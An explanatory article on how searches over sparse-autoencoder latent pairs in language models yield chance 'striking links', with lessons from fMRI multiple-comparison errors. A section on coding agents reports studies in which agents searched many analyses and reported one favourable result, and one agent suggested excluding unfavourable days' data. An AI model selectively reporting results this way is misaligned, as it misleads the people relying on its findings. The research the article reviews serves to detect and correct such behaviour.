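# Guarding interpretability findings against cherry-picked surprising associations

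## What a link between two concepts inside a model is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain its predictions by the computations inside it. They often break the model's internal state into parts that a person can name, such as one for a famous bridge or one for French text, and study how the parts relate. A link is a measured relation between two such parts. Most links are unsurprising, like one between "dog" and "pet". A few connect concepts that nobody would have expected to be related, and these attract the most attention.

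### From activations to latents

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates this list, called the residual stream. The numbers at any one point are the model's activations. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the list and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the list.

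Early attempts to find out what each neuron stands for turned up some with no single meaning, which researchers call polysemantic. A well-known example in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions in the space of activations, each involving many neurons.

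That explanation is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view of another Qwen model, but grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Part of the disagreement is about whether to interpret a neuron by its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John" to the output. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports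 that the number of neurons a model needs for each token grows with its size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. The outcome will affect which units people study, but it matters less for false links, which can arise with any set of units large enough to compare in pairs.

Most of the work on links so far uses learned units, and the standard tool for learning them is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list:

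$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder direction of unit $i$ (what it picks up), and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction (what it puts back). Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity:

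$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The second term makes the list sparse because each active unit adds to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ results in fewer active units but a worse reconstruction.

Each unit is called a latent, and the full set is called a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent outside the dictionary. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never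 active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Many papers call these units "features". Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom prefer "latents", and reserve "feature" for whatever the language model itself uses. The distinction matters here because a link between two latents is first a link between two parts of an approximation.

### How latents get their labels

After training, a latent has an index number but no name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a concept, for practical purposes, as a natural-language description, and a person or a model has to write that description. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common method. They show a language model ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, and ask it what distinguishes the first ten. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit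 Tracing*, sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

A latent's concept label is a hypothesis about what the latent represents, and it tends to fit strong activations better than weak ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Any link measure that counts every non-zero activation therefore includes cases the label does not describe, and a wrong label alone can make a link seem surprising.

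### Four measures of a link

**Co-activation** asks how often two latents are active together. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the shares of texts in which each is active, and $p_{ij}$ the share in which both are. If the latents were independent, $p_{ij}$ would equal $p_i p_j$. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, scales the difference between the two:

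$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) uses their ratio instead:

$$\mathrm{NPMI} = \frac{\log\,[\,p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)\,]}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

NPMI runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (independent) to +1 (only together). If two latents are each active in 1 per cent of documents and share half of those documents, phi is 0.49 and NPMI is 0.74. With the same phi, two latents that are each active in half of all documents have an NPMI of only 0.41.

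The gap comes from rarity. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, fixes the strength of association at an odds ratio of 16 and varies only how common the two events are. The unnormalised score rises from 0.68 when each event occurs half the time to 3.96 when each occurs once in a thousand. Rare events also have the fewest observations, so the highest scores tend to be based on the least data. Normalising reduces this problem but, as the example shows, does not remove it.

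The strength of a link also depends on the window of text in which two latents must both be active to count as co-active. Clarke and colleagues use a single token, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use a block of 256 tokens in *The Geometry of Concepts*, and Jiang and colleagues use a whole document. A latent for Croatian and a latent for emojis could be strongly linked by document but hardly at all by token.

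Co-activation reflects the texts as much as the model, so two latents may activate together only because two topics appear together on the internet. Jiang and colleagues use this to study texts, including ones written by quite different models, by running them through a "reader" model.

**Cosine similarity** compares the decoder directions of two latents and needs no text at all once the dictionary exists:

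$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the two latents add nearly the same thing to the model's state. Two latents for neighbouring topics in mathematics might score well above zero, while unrelated ones should score close to zero. The measure doesn't show whether the latents are ever active together or whether either affects the other. A similarity can also have a trivial cause. Li and colleagues searched for geometric relations between concepts, such as the one between a country and its capital, and at first found mostly noise. They found that word length was the largest axis of variation in the activations of an early layer.

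**A virtual weight** is the direct connection from a latent $s$ in an earlier layer to a latent $t$ in a later one. What $s$ adds to the residual stream is still there when the later layer computes $t$, so the strength of the connection is the product of one latent's decoder direction and the other's encoder direction:

$$V_{s \to t} = \mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

Ameisen and colleagues use dictionaries in which one latent adds to several layers, so they sum the decoder directions over all the layers in between. The same multiplication works for tokens and outputs. In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A virtual weight shows that a connection exists in the model's arithmetic,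 but not that the model ever uses it. Some large virtual weights are interference weights, which are by-products of fitting many features into few dimensions.

**An intervention** changes one latent and observes another. If $a_t$ is the activation of $t$ on some prompt, the effect of $s$ is the change when the researcher switches $s$ off:

$$\Delta_{s \to t} = a_t - a_t^{(s\ \mathrm{off})}$$

Doing this for every pair is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect with a gradient, the rate at which the input to $t$ changes with the activation of $s$. Ameisen and colleagues compute such estimates for all the latents active on one prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. An edge in the graph is

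$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient with the model's attention pattern (which earlier tokens it draws on) and its other non-linear steps frozen. In effect it is a virtual weight for that prompt, with the paths through attention included. One of their prompts leads a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph has edges from latents for "Digital" towards latents that promote an output starting with "DA". When the researchers suppressed the "Digital" latents in the model itself, the "DA" latents weakened, as the graph predicted.

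Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one latent on another, summed over all paths in the graph, with the effect of removing the first latent. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good enough for choosing what to test, but many individual edges could still be wrong. One source of error is that the graph keeps the attention pattern frozen, while a latent may act by changing that pattern.

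Of the four measures, only an actual intervention directly tests cause and effect in the model. It does so only for the prompts tried, and it does not show that the labels are correct. A null result is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to cases where removing a component changes nothing because a redundant pathway compensates.

### Nulls and p-values

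An NPMI of 0.5 means little until it is compared with a null, which is a description of the values the measure would take if there were no link of the kind claimed. The simplest null is independence, which Clarke and colleagues use when they compare the observed rate of co-activation with $p_i p_j$. A null can also be built by shuffling. Li and colleagues tested whether latents that are active together also point in similar directions, then repeated the analysis with the cluster labels randomly permuted. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations from the shuffled results. This is overwhelming evidence that co-activation and direction are related across the dictionary as a whole, but it provides almost no evidence about any particular pair of latents.

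The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose two latents are each active in 10 documents out of 10,000, and they share one document. Under independence, the chance of sharing at least one is about 1 in 100, so p is about 0.01, and NPMI is 0.5. With two shared documents, p falls to about 0.00004 and NPMI rises to 0.62. Horace Barlow, the neuroscientist whose idea of "suspicious coincidences" Williams examines, held that even a single joint occurrence is significant if the events are rare enough, which is correct for one pair chosen in advance.

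A small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis used to compute it. Independence is an easy null to reject. Clarke and colleagues found that real rates of co-activation vary much more widely than independence predicts, with many pairs activating together far less often and some more often. The fact that texts have topics could alone explain much of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a starker case, in which 300 sentences from film reviews were run through BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. Some components of the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p below 0.05. The usual correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. The paper also describes an error that no such correction can fix, which is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Reporting co-activation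 in a set of documents as an association "in the model" is an error of this type.

### Striking links

A striking link is a strong link between two latents whose concept labels seem unrelated. To find such links, Jiang and colleagues compute NPMI for every pair of latents, measure how similar the two labels are in meaning, and keep the pairs with high NPMI and low similarity (above 0.6 and below 0.2 in one experiment). They tested this filter by hiding ten texts with planted oddities, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The filter recovered the planted links, while a language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them only for some orderings of the documents.

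People search for such links because some of them matter. In a collection of internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, a bias that anyone training a model on those comments would want to know about. Other links are artefacts. In the training data of the model Tulu-3, latents for mathematics in the prompts occurred together with latents for "hope" in the responses, because an earlier model had been told to write the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". This finding concerned only the data. The researchers then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and even used it on some coding questions, while a comparable Llama model never did.

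Safety audits are another reason to look for unexpected links. Li and colleagues recount an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at latents active on worrying behaviour. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Auditors cannot list hidden behaviours in advance, so they have to search for links they did not expect. Such links are easy to over-interpret. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for lying and deception, warned that a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie.

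The filter doesn't separate discoveries from mistakes. The measurement is the only evidence for a surprising link, whereas anyone would expect "dog" and "pet" to go together without it. Two rare latents that happen to share two documents would pass a threshold of 0.6, and if their labels are unrelated, as the labels of most random pairs are, they would pass the second test too. So would a pair in which a bad label hides an obvious connection. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by having a language model judge afresh whether each concept is present in the texts, and then recomputing the link. The pairs from their filter held up better than those from the rival methods, but a dictionary like theirs, with 65,536 latents, has about two billion possible pairs.

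## How a search over pairs turns up striking links by chance

A dictionary of $k$ latents has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Jiang and colleagues search a dictionary of 65,536 latents, which has 2,147,450,880 pairs. With that many pairs, some will look strongly linked by chance even if all the latents are unrelated.

### Two billion tests on noise

Suppose that all the latents are unrelated and a researcher tests every pair. On average, 5 per cent of the tests, or about 107 million, will give a p-value below 0.05, and about 2.1 million will give one below 0.001. The smallest p-value in the whole search is likely to be around 5 in 10 billion. The two averages hold even though the tests overlap (each latent takes part in 65,535 of them). For very rare latents, these averages are upper limits, because the count of shared documents can only be a whole number.

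The strength of the links behaves in a similar way. Over $n$ independent documents, the correlation between two unrelated latents varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 documents. The largest of $M$ such correlations is roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

With 1,000 documents and 2.1 billion pairs, the largest correlation expected from noise alone is about 0.2. The same correlation would be very strong evidence of a real association if the pair had been chosen in advance.

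A smaller dictionary helps only modestly, because $M$ enters only through its logarithm. With 1,000 latents instead of 65,536, the largest chance correlation is still 0.16. More documents help much more. With 65,536 latents and 10,000 documents, the largest chance correlation falls to 0.07. The documents have to be independent, though. If 1,000 documents are really 250 texts that each appear four times, the largest chance correlation is about 0.4.

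### Rare latents

The formula works for latents active in a fair share of the documents, and chance will not push pairs of them past a strict threshold. If two latents are each active in half of the documents, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an NPMI of only 0.15. Chance can push pairs of rare latents past the threshold, because NPMI is sensitive to rarity.

Consider an illustration, which is not a finding about any study. In a collection of 5,000 documents, two unrelated latents are each active in five documents, and they happen to share one. Their NPMI is

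$$\frac{\log\,[\,0.0002/(0.001 \times 0.001)\,]}{-\log 0.0002} = \frac{5.30}{8.52} = 0.62$$

Two such latents have about a 1 in 200 chance of sharing at least one document. Ten thousand of them form about 50 million pairs, so about 250,000 pairs reach an NPMI of 0.62 or more by chance.

This number depends heavily on how rare the latents are. The table shows the same calculation for latents active in 10 and in 20 of the 5,000 documents.

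| Documents in which each latent is active | Shared documents needed for an NPMI above 0.6 | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 10,000 such latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1.5 million | 34 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 in 15 billion | 0.003 |

Ignoring latents active in fewer than 20 documents would therefore remove almost all of these coincidences. It would also remove any real links between rarer latents, which may be the links a safety auditor most wants to find. The auditor can avoid this by collecting enough documents that the rare latents are active in at least 20.

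The second part of the filter, which keeps only pairs with dissimilar labels, removes obvious links but lets these coincidences through, so they make up a larger share of the results. In an invented example, a search returns 100,000 strong links. Of these, 98,000 are obvious, like the link between "dog" and "pet", 1,000 are real and surprising, and 1,000 are coincidences. Removing the obvious links raises the share of coincidences from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

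### What the planted texts test

How much this affects the search by Jiang and colleagues depends on their procedure. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and record which latents in the 50th layer are active on at least one token. They found labels for 61,521 latents, which gives about 1.9 billion pairs. They then drop pairs in which a language model judges a label to be merely syntactic. When they study real collections, they can also drop pairs that mostly occur on the same token or on neighbouring ones. Such pairs tend to be two poorly labelled latents for one concept, or two latents that respond to the same rare token.

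In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post about the same project, Nick and Lily also filter out latents that are active very rarely or very often, because these may distort NPMI. This is the right kind of protection against the coincidences in the table, but how well it works depends on the cutoff. The later paper's appendix on correlations mentions latents "of sufficient frequency" without giving a number. A minimum of five documents and a minimum of 20 would both fit that description, but their results in the illustration differ by a factor of tens of millions.

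The planted texts are the main test of the method. Besides the Croatian texts with emojis, they included baseball rules in slang and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. In addition to the collection of 1,000 texts, Jiang and colleagues built one of 10,000, of which between 0.1 and 1 per cent were planted. They kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 and a label similarity below 0.2, and counted a pair as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords. For the Croatian texts, one label had to contain a word such as "croatian" or "slavic" and the other "emoticon" or "emoji". The search found relevant pairs even at the lowest rate, and their share of the candidates grew with the number of planted texts.

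A language model that read the same collection in ten batches was less dependable. When 1 per cent of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. So the search over latents is more sensitive, meaning it more often finds a link that is there.

A researcher can't use the planted texts to measure how often the search returns false links, because the background texts, which came from a large public collection called the Pile, contain real associations of their own. A candidate unrelated to the planted texts may be one of those associations or a coincidence, and the keywords don't distinguish the two. To count false positives, a researcher needs data with no real links. One way to do this is to shuffle each latent's activations among the documents and run the whole search again.

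### What the language-model judge tests

The language-model judge re-checked candidates from two real collections, 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. These candidates generally outscored those from two rival methods, a language model asked to propose links and a statistical topic model. Jiang and colleagues also compared the candidates with 100 random pairs of latents, most of which scored low.

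This check can refute a link. A language model had proposed that criticism of "fake news" in the internet comments goes together with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the judge found no comment in its sample that contained both.

However, the judge reads texts from the same collection in which the search found the link. If two unrelated concepts happen to share one document out of 5,000, an accurate judge will confirm that both are in it. The check is therefore much better at catching bad labels than coincidences. Still, the judge may find a concept in documents where the latent did not activate, which would make a single shared document less remarkable.

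The comparison with random pairs doesn't solve this problem either, because a random sample shows what typical pairs look like, while the search picks out the most extreme ones. In the illustration above, a random pair of latents has a 1 in 200 chance of passing the threshold. A sample of 100 pairs would most likely contain none that pass, even though the full set contains 250,000.

The search's false-positive rate is therefore unknown. It could be low, especially if the frequency cutoff is strict. Jiang and colleagues do not present the candidates as established results, and they expect a practitioner to read the texts behind each pair and form a hypothesis. Nick and Lily warn that candidates often result from poor labelling or from a single token that triggers both latents. The risk is greater when someone else picks a pair from the list and reports it without describing the search that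 produced it.

### Hidden comparisons

The number of pairs is easy to calculate, but a typical study also involves comparisons that nobody counts, because the researcher makes them while deciding how to do the analysis.

The same project involved several ordinary choices of method that the results could have influenced. Jiang and colleagues considered a second link measure, conditional occurrence, which is the larger of the two probabilities that one latent is active given the other. They plotted both measures for a million sampled pairs and chose NPMI, partly because it made a threshold easier to set. The NPMI cutoff is 0.6 for the internet comments and 0.8 for the larger planted collection, and the earlier post uses 0.8 for a set of chatbot responses. The cutoff for label similarity is 0.2 in some places and 0.3 in others. These choices are reasonable for exploratory work, and the project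 discloses them, but a reader who sees only one striking pair doesn't know about them.

Other choices multiply the number of pairs directly. If a researcher trains a dictionary of 65,536 latents for each of ten layers and compares latents both within and across layers, there are about 215 billion pairs. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million latents, which alone form nearly 600 trillion pairs.

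Suppose a researcher tries four link measures, ten layers, two dictionaries and five sets of prompts, which makes 400 versions of the analysis. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how strict the test was. If the researcher cares about one particular pair and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about 20 of the 400 versions will pass by chance. These false positives will tend to cluster because the versions overlap, but the researcher needs only one. If the researcher instead searches all pairs and accepts only links stronger than the largest chance correlation, the extra versions weaken the evidence much less. By the formula above, running 400 searches, each over 1,000 documents, raises that maximum only from 0.21 to 0.23.

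Anyone who cannot reconstruct every comparison has to estimate the number of versions. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten hardly matters for a link far above the chance maximum, but it can reverse the result for a link that only just passed. Moving the threshold after seeing the results is harder to correct, because the strictness of the test then depends on the link the researcher hopes to report.

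### Agents that search and report one result

Until recently, a researcher's time limited how many versions of an analysis they could try. Coding agents, language-model programs that write and run code on their own, have largely removed that limit. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that when another analysis takes almost no effort, an agent can keep searching until a pattern looks stable or publishable.

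The clearest measurement of the effect comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which every effect of the programme was zero. They gave agents the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a result with p at or below 0.05 in 54 per cent of runs, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent. A valid test chosen in advance would have done so in 5 per cent.

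The size of the search explains much of this. The trial had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. If those 18 outcomes were independent, at least one would have p below 0.05 in about 60 per cent of datasets. The agents could also choose which participants to include and what to adjust for. Each analysis could be valid on its own, because the error came from choosing the program and testing it on the same data. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's final programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave false positives in only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of cases.

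The remedy in *Inference After Coding Agents* uses the fact that one can run an agent again. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the data and applies the agent's final program to each. This divides the samples into those where the program gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one and those where it does not. The researcher then restarts the agent on samples from both groups and records how often it picks the same analysis. If $u$ is the reported p-value, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares of restarts that pick the analysis again in the favourable and unfavourable groups, the corrected p-value is

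$$p_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

An agent that ignores the results has $a_1 = a_0$, so its p-value stays the same. In the simulated trial, Luna returned to its original analysis in 10.1 per cent of the favourable samples and 0.31 per cent of the unfavourable ones. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25.

With this correction, the share of false positives fell from 98 to 5.1 per cent. On data from three published experiments, with a made-up or shuffled treatment that could have no effect, it fell from 97 to 5.9 per cent. The correction also reduced power. When the data contained a modest real effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79 per cent of the time, and the corrected test detected it 50 per cent of the time.

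The method would be hard to apply to striking links. It requires the agent to be reasonably likely to choose the same analysis again, and an agent with two billion pairs to choose from may never pick the same pair twice. Even in the simulated trial, 19 of 99 analyses recurred in none of the restarts.

An agent's own caution is not a reliable safeguard. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but their p-values were still invalid because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. On immigration survey data, Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.4 times as likely to return to its analysis when the result was significant. This kind of selection is not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout on a different dataset.

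Readers usually cannot detect the search from the final report. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap widened from round to round, and again when the agents chose which model to report. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to break any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

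An AI reviewer nevertheless found no major error in 86 per cent of the reports. Human reviewers, by majority vote, passed 78 per cent of a smaller sample. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about 1.68 US dollars, so 160 agents could fit 16,000 models for roughly 270 dollars. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. For a link between latents, researchers would show where the reported strength falls among the strengths obtained with other layers, dictionaries and link measures. This would measure how unusual the chosen analysis is, but not whether the link is due to chance.

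Similar behaviour occurs in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of its product on different groups of users. In some sessions, the agent suggested ways to get a positive result, such as leaving out data from unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics and after-the-fact exclusions.

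However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents in two case studies of AI research started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Two projects are too few to show how often agents behave this well, but they suggest that the task and the instructions matter. The agents in the simulated trial were under some pressure to find something, and a request for the most surprising link in a model would create the same pressure.

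These experiments used survey data, trials and product tests, so they do not show how often agents report false links between latents. Agents have more opportunity to do so when they can search billions of pairs instead of 18 outcomes. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out that agents analysing data usually have no direct access to experiments, but an agent studying a language model can switch off a latent and observe the result in seconds. It can therefore test a link quickly, but it can also quickly try hundreds of interventions and report the one that worked. A complete record of the attempts would expose this and let a reader count the comparisons. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which investigates whether AI systems that conduct research report only their most favourable results, requires each system to keep a version-controlled log of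 every trial it runs.

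## What brain imaging learned from testing thousands of locations

Neuroscientists faced the same problem long before anyone searched a dictionary of latents. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. One image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate test on each. Starting around 2009, researchers found several ways this analysis can go wrong, and correcting for the number of tests fixes only one of them.

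### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They compared the signal in each of 8,064 voxels during the photographs and during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. When they controlled the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxel passed, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

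At a threshold of 0.001, about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. That sixteen passed is not very surprising, because standard processing blurs the image, so neighbouring voxels share their noise and tend to pass together. For the same reason, the rule about groups of three gave little protection. Stanford Law School's blog quotes Bennett as having expected some false positives, but not three side by side along the midline of the fish's brain, which is the shape a real result would have.

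In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues criticised researchers for using the same cutoff whether a study tested 15,000 voxels or 45,000. They cited simulations in which requiring a p-value below 0.005 and at least ten adjacent voxels still produced a "significant" cluster in pure noise almost every time. All the major software packages already offered corrections for multiple tests, but many researchers did not use them. In 2008, 74 per cent of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* reported corrected results, but only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference session did. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers did not want to risk losing their results.

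The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections. But the change was slow. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, and 41 per cent of them reported no formal correction.

### Selecting and measuring on the same data

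A proper correction helps to establish that an effect exists. It does not make the measured size of the effect accurate. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Such values are hard to believe, because noise in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

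$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} = r_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{\mathrm{reliability}_A \times \mathrm{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability here is roughly how closely the results agree when a researcher repeats a measurement. Vul and colleagues put it at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.74 even if the true correlation were perfect.

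Vul and colleagues found 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and personality scores, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 teams that replied, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. This circular analysis can produce strong correlations between unrelated things. To demonstrate this, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed a high correlation threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

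To see where the inflation comes from, suppose a study tests 11,000 independent locations in 20 participants. Activity has a true correlation of 0.3 with a personality score in 1,000 of the locations and no correlation with it in the other 10,000. The researcher keeps every positive correlation with a p-value below 0.001, which with 20 participants requires an observed correlation of at least 0.68.

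| True correlation | Locations tested | Locations that pass | Average correlation in the same data | Average correlation in new participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | about 17 | about 0.72 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 10,000 | about 5 | about 0.72 | 0 |

A location with a true correlation of 0.3 can pass only if noise pushes its measured correlation above 0.68, so every real effect in the table is exaggerated. Real and false effects both average about 0.72 in measured strength, so telling them apart would require new data.

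Plotting the data does not reveal the problem either. Many of the articles included scatterplots to show that a few extreme participants were not driving the result, but Vul and colleagues produced equally convincing plots from random numbers. Circular analysis can also create an apparent contrast between groups. In one study, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen each region because of its high correlation in one sex, so only that correlation was inflated. Someone who picks the strongest links in one language model and then looks for them in another would create the same kind of contrast.

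In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 for this error. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers, and another 20 did not give enough detail to tell. They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular part.

They also showed that the error can occur even when the training and test data seem to be separate. They used activity in one part of the brain to predict which of two tasks a person was doing and what kind of object the person was looking at. They trained the classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both predictions, but it was just as high when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, because they had used all the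 runs to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the kind of object, which was still significant.

In a second demonstration, they simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison should have been significant in 5 of the 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. The region was real, but the search tended to include voxels at its edges where noise happened to raise the response to A.

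The criticised researchers did not dispute the arithmetic. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that a whole-brain search is a valid single test for where a correlation exists, and that the reported correlations only describe the result of that search. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), called Vul et al.'s case overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results.

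In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists. But they quoted several researchers who treated the size of the correlations as a finding, including one who called them "insanely strong". Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. The only reanalysis they knew of reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent.

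The critics had a fair point about whether the correlations exist, and Vul and colleagues were right about their strength. A researcher who reports both needs separate data to measure the strength. Vul and colleagues recommended either choosing the voxels without looking at the personality scores or finding them in one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) took the second approach. It searched the whole brain in half of its data and found, among other things, a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. The study publicly registered this correlation as a prediction and then tested it in the other half, where it failed.

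### When the correction itself is wrong

By the 2010s most fMRI studies corrected for multiple tests, usually with a cluster-based method. The software first marks every voxel that passes a lenient threshold, such as p below 0.01. It then checks whether any group of adjacent marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. The result depends on a mathematical model of how noise spreads through the brain.

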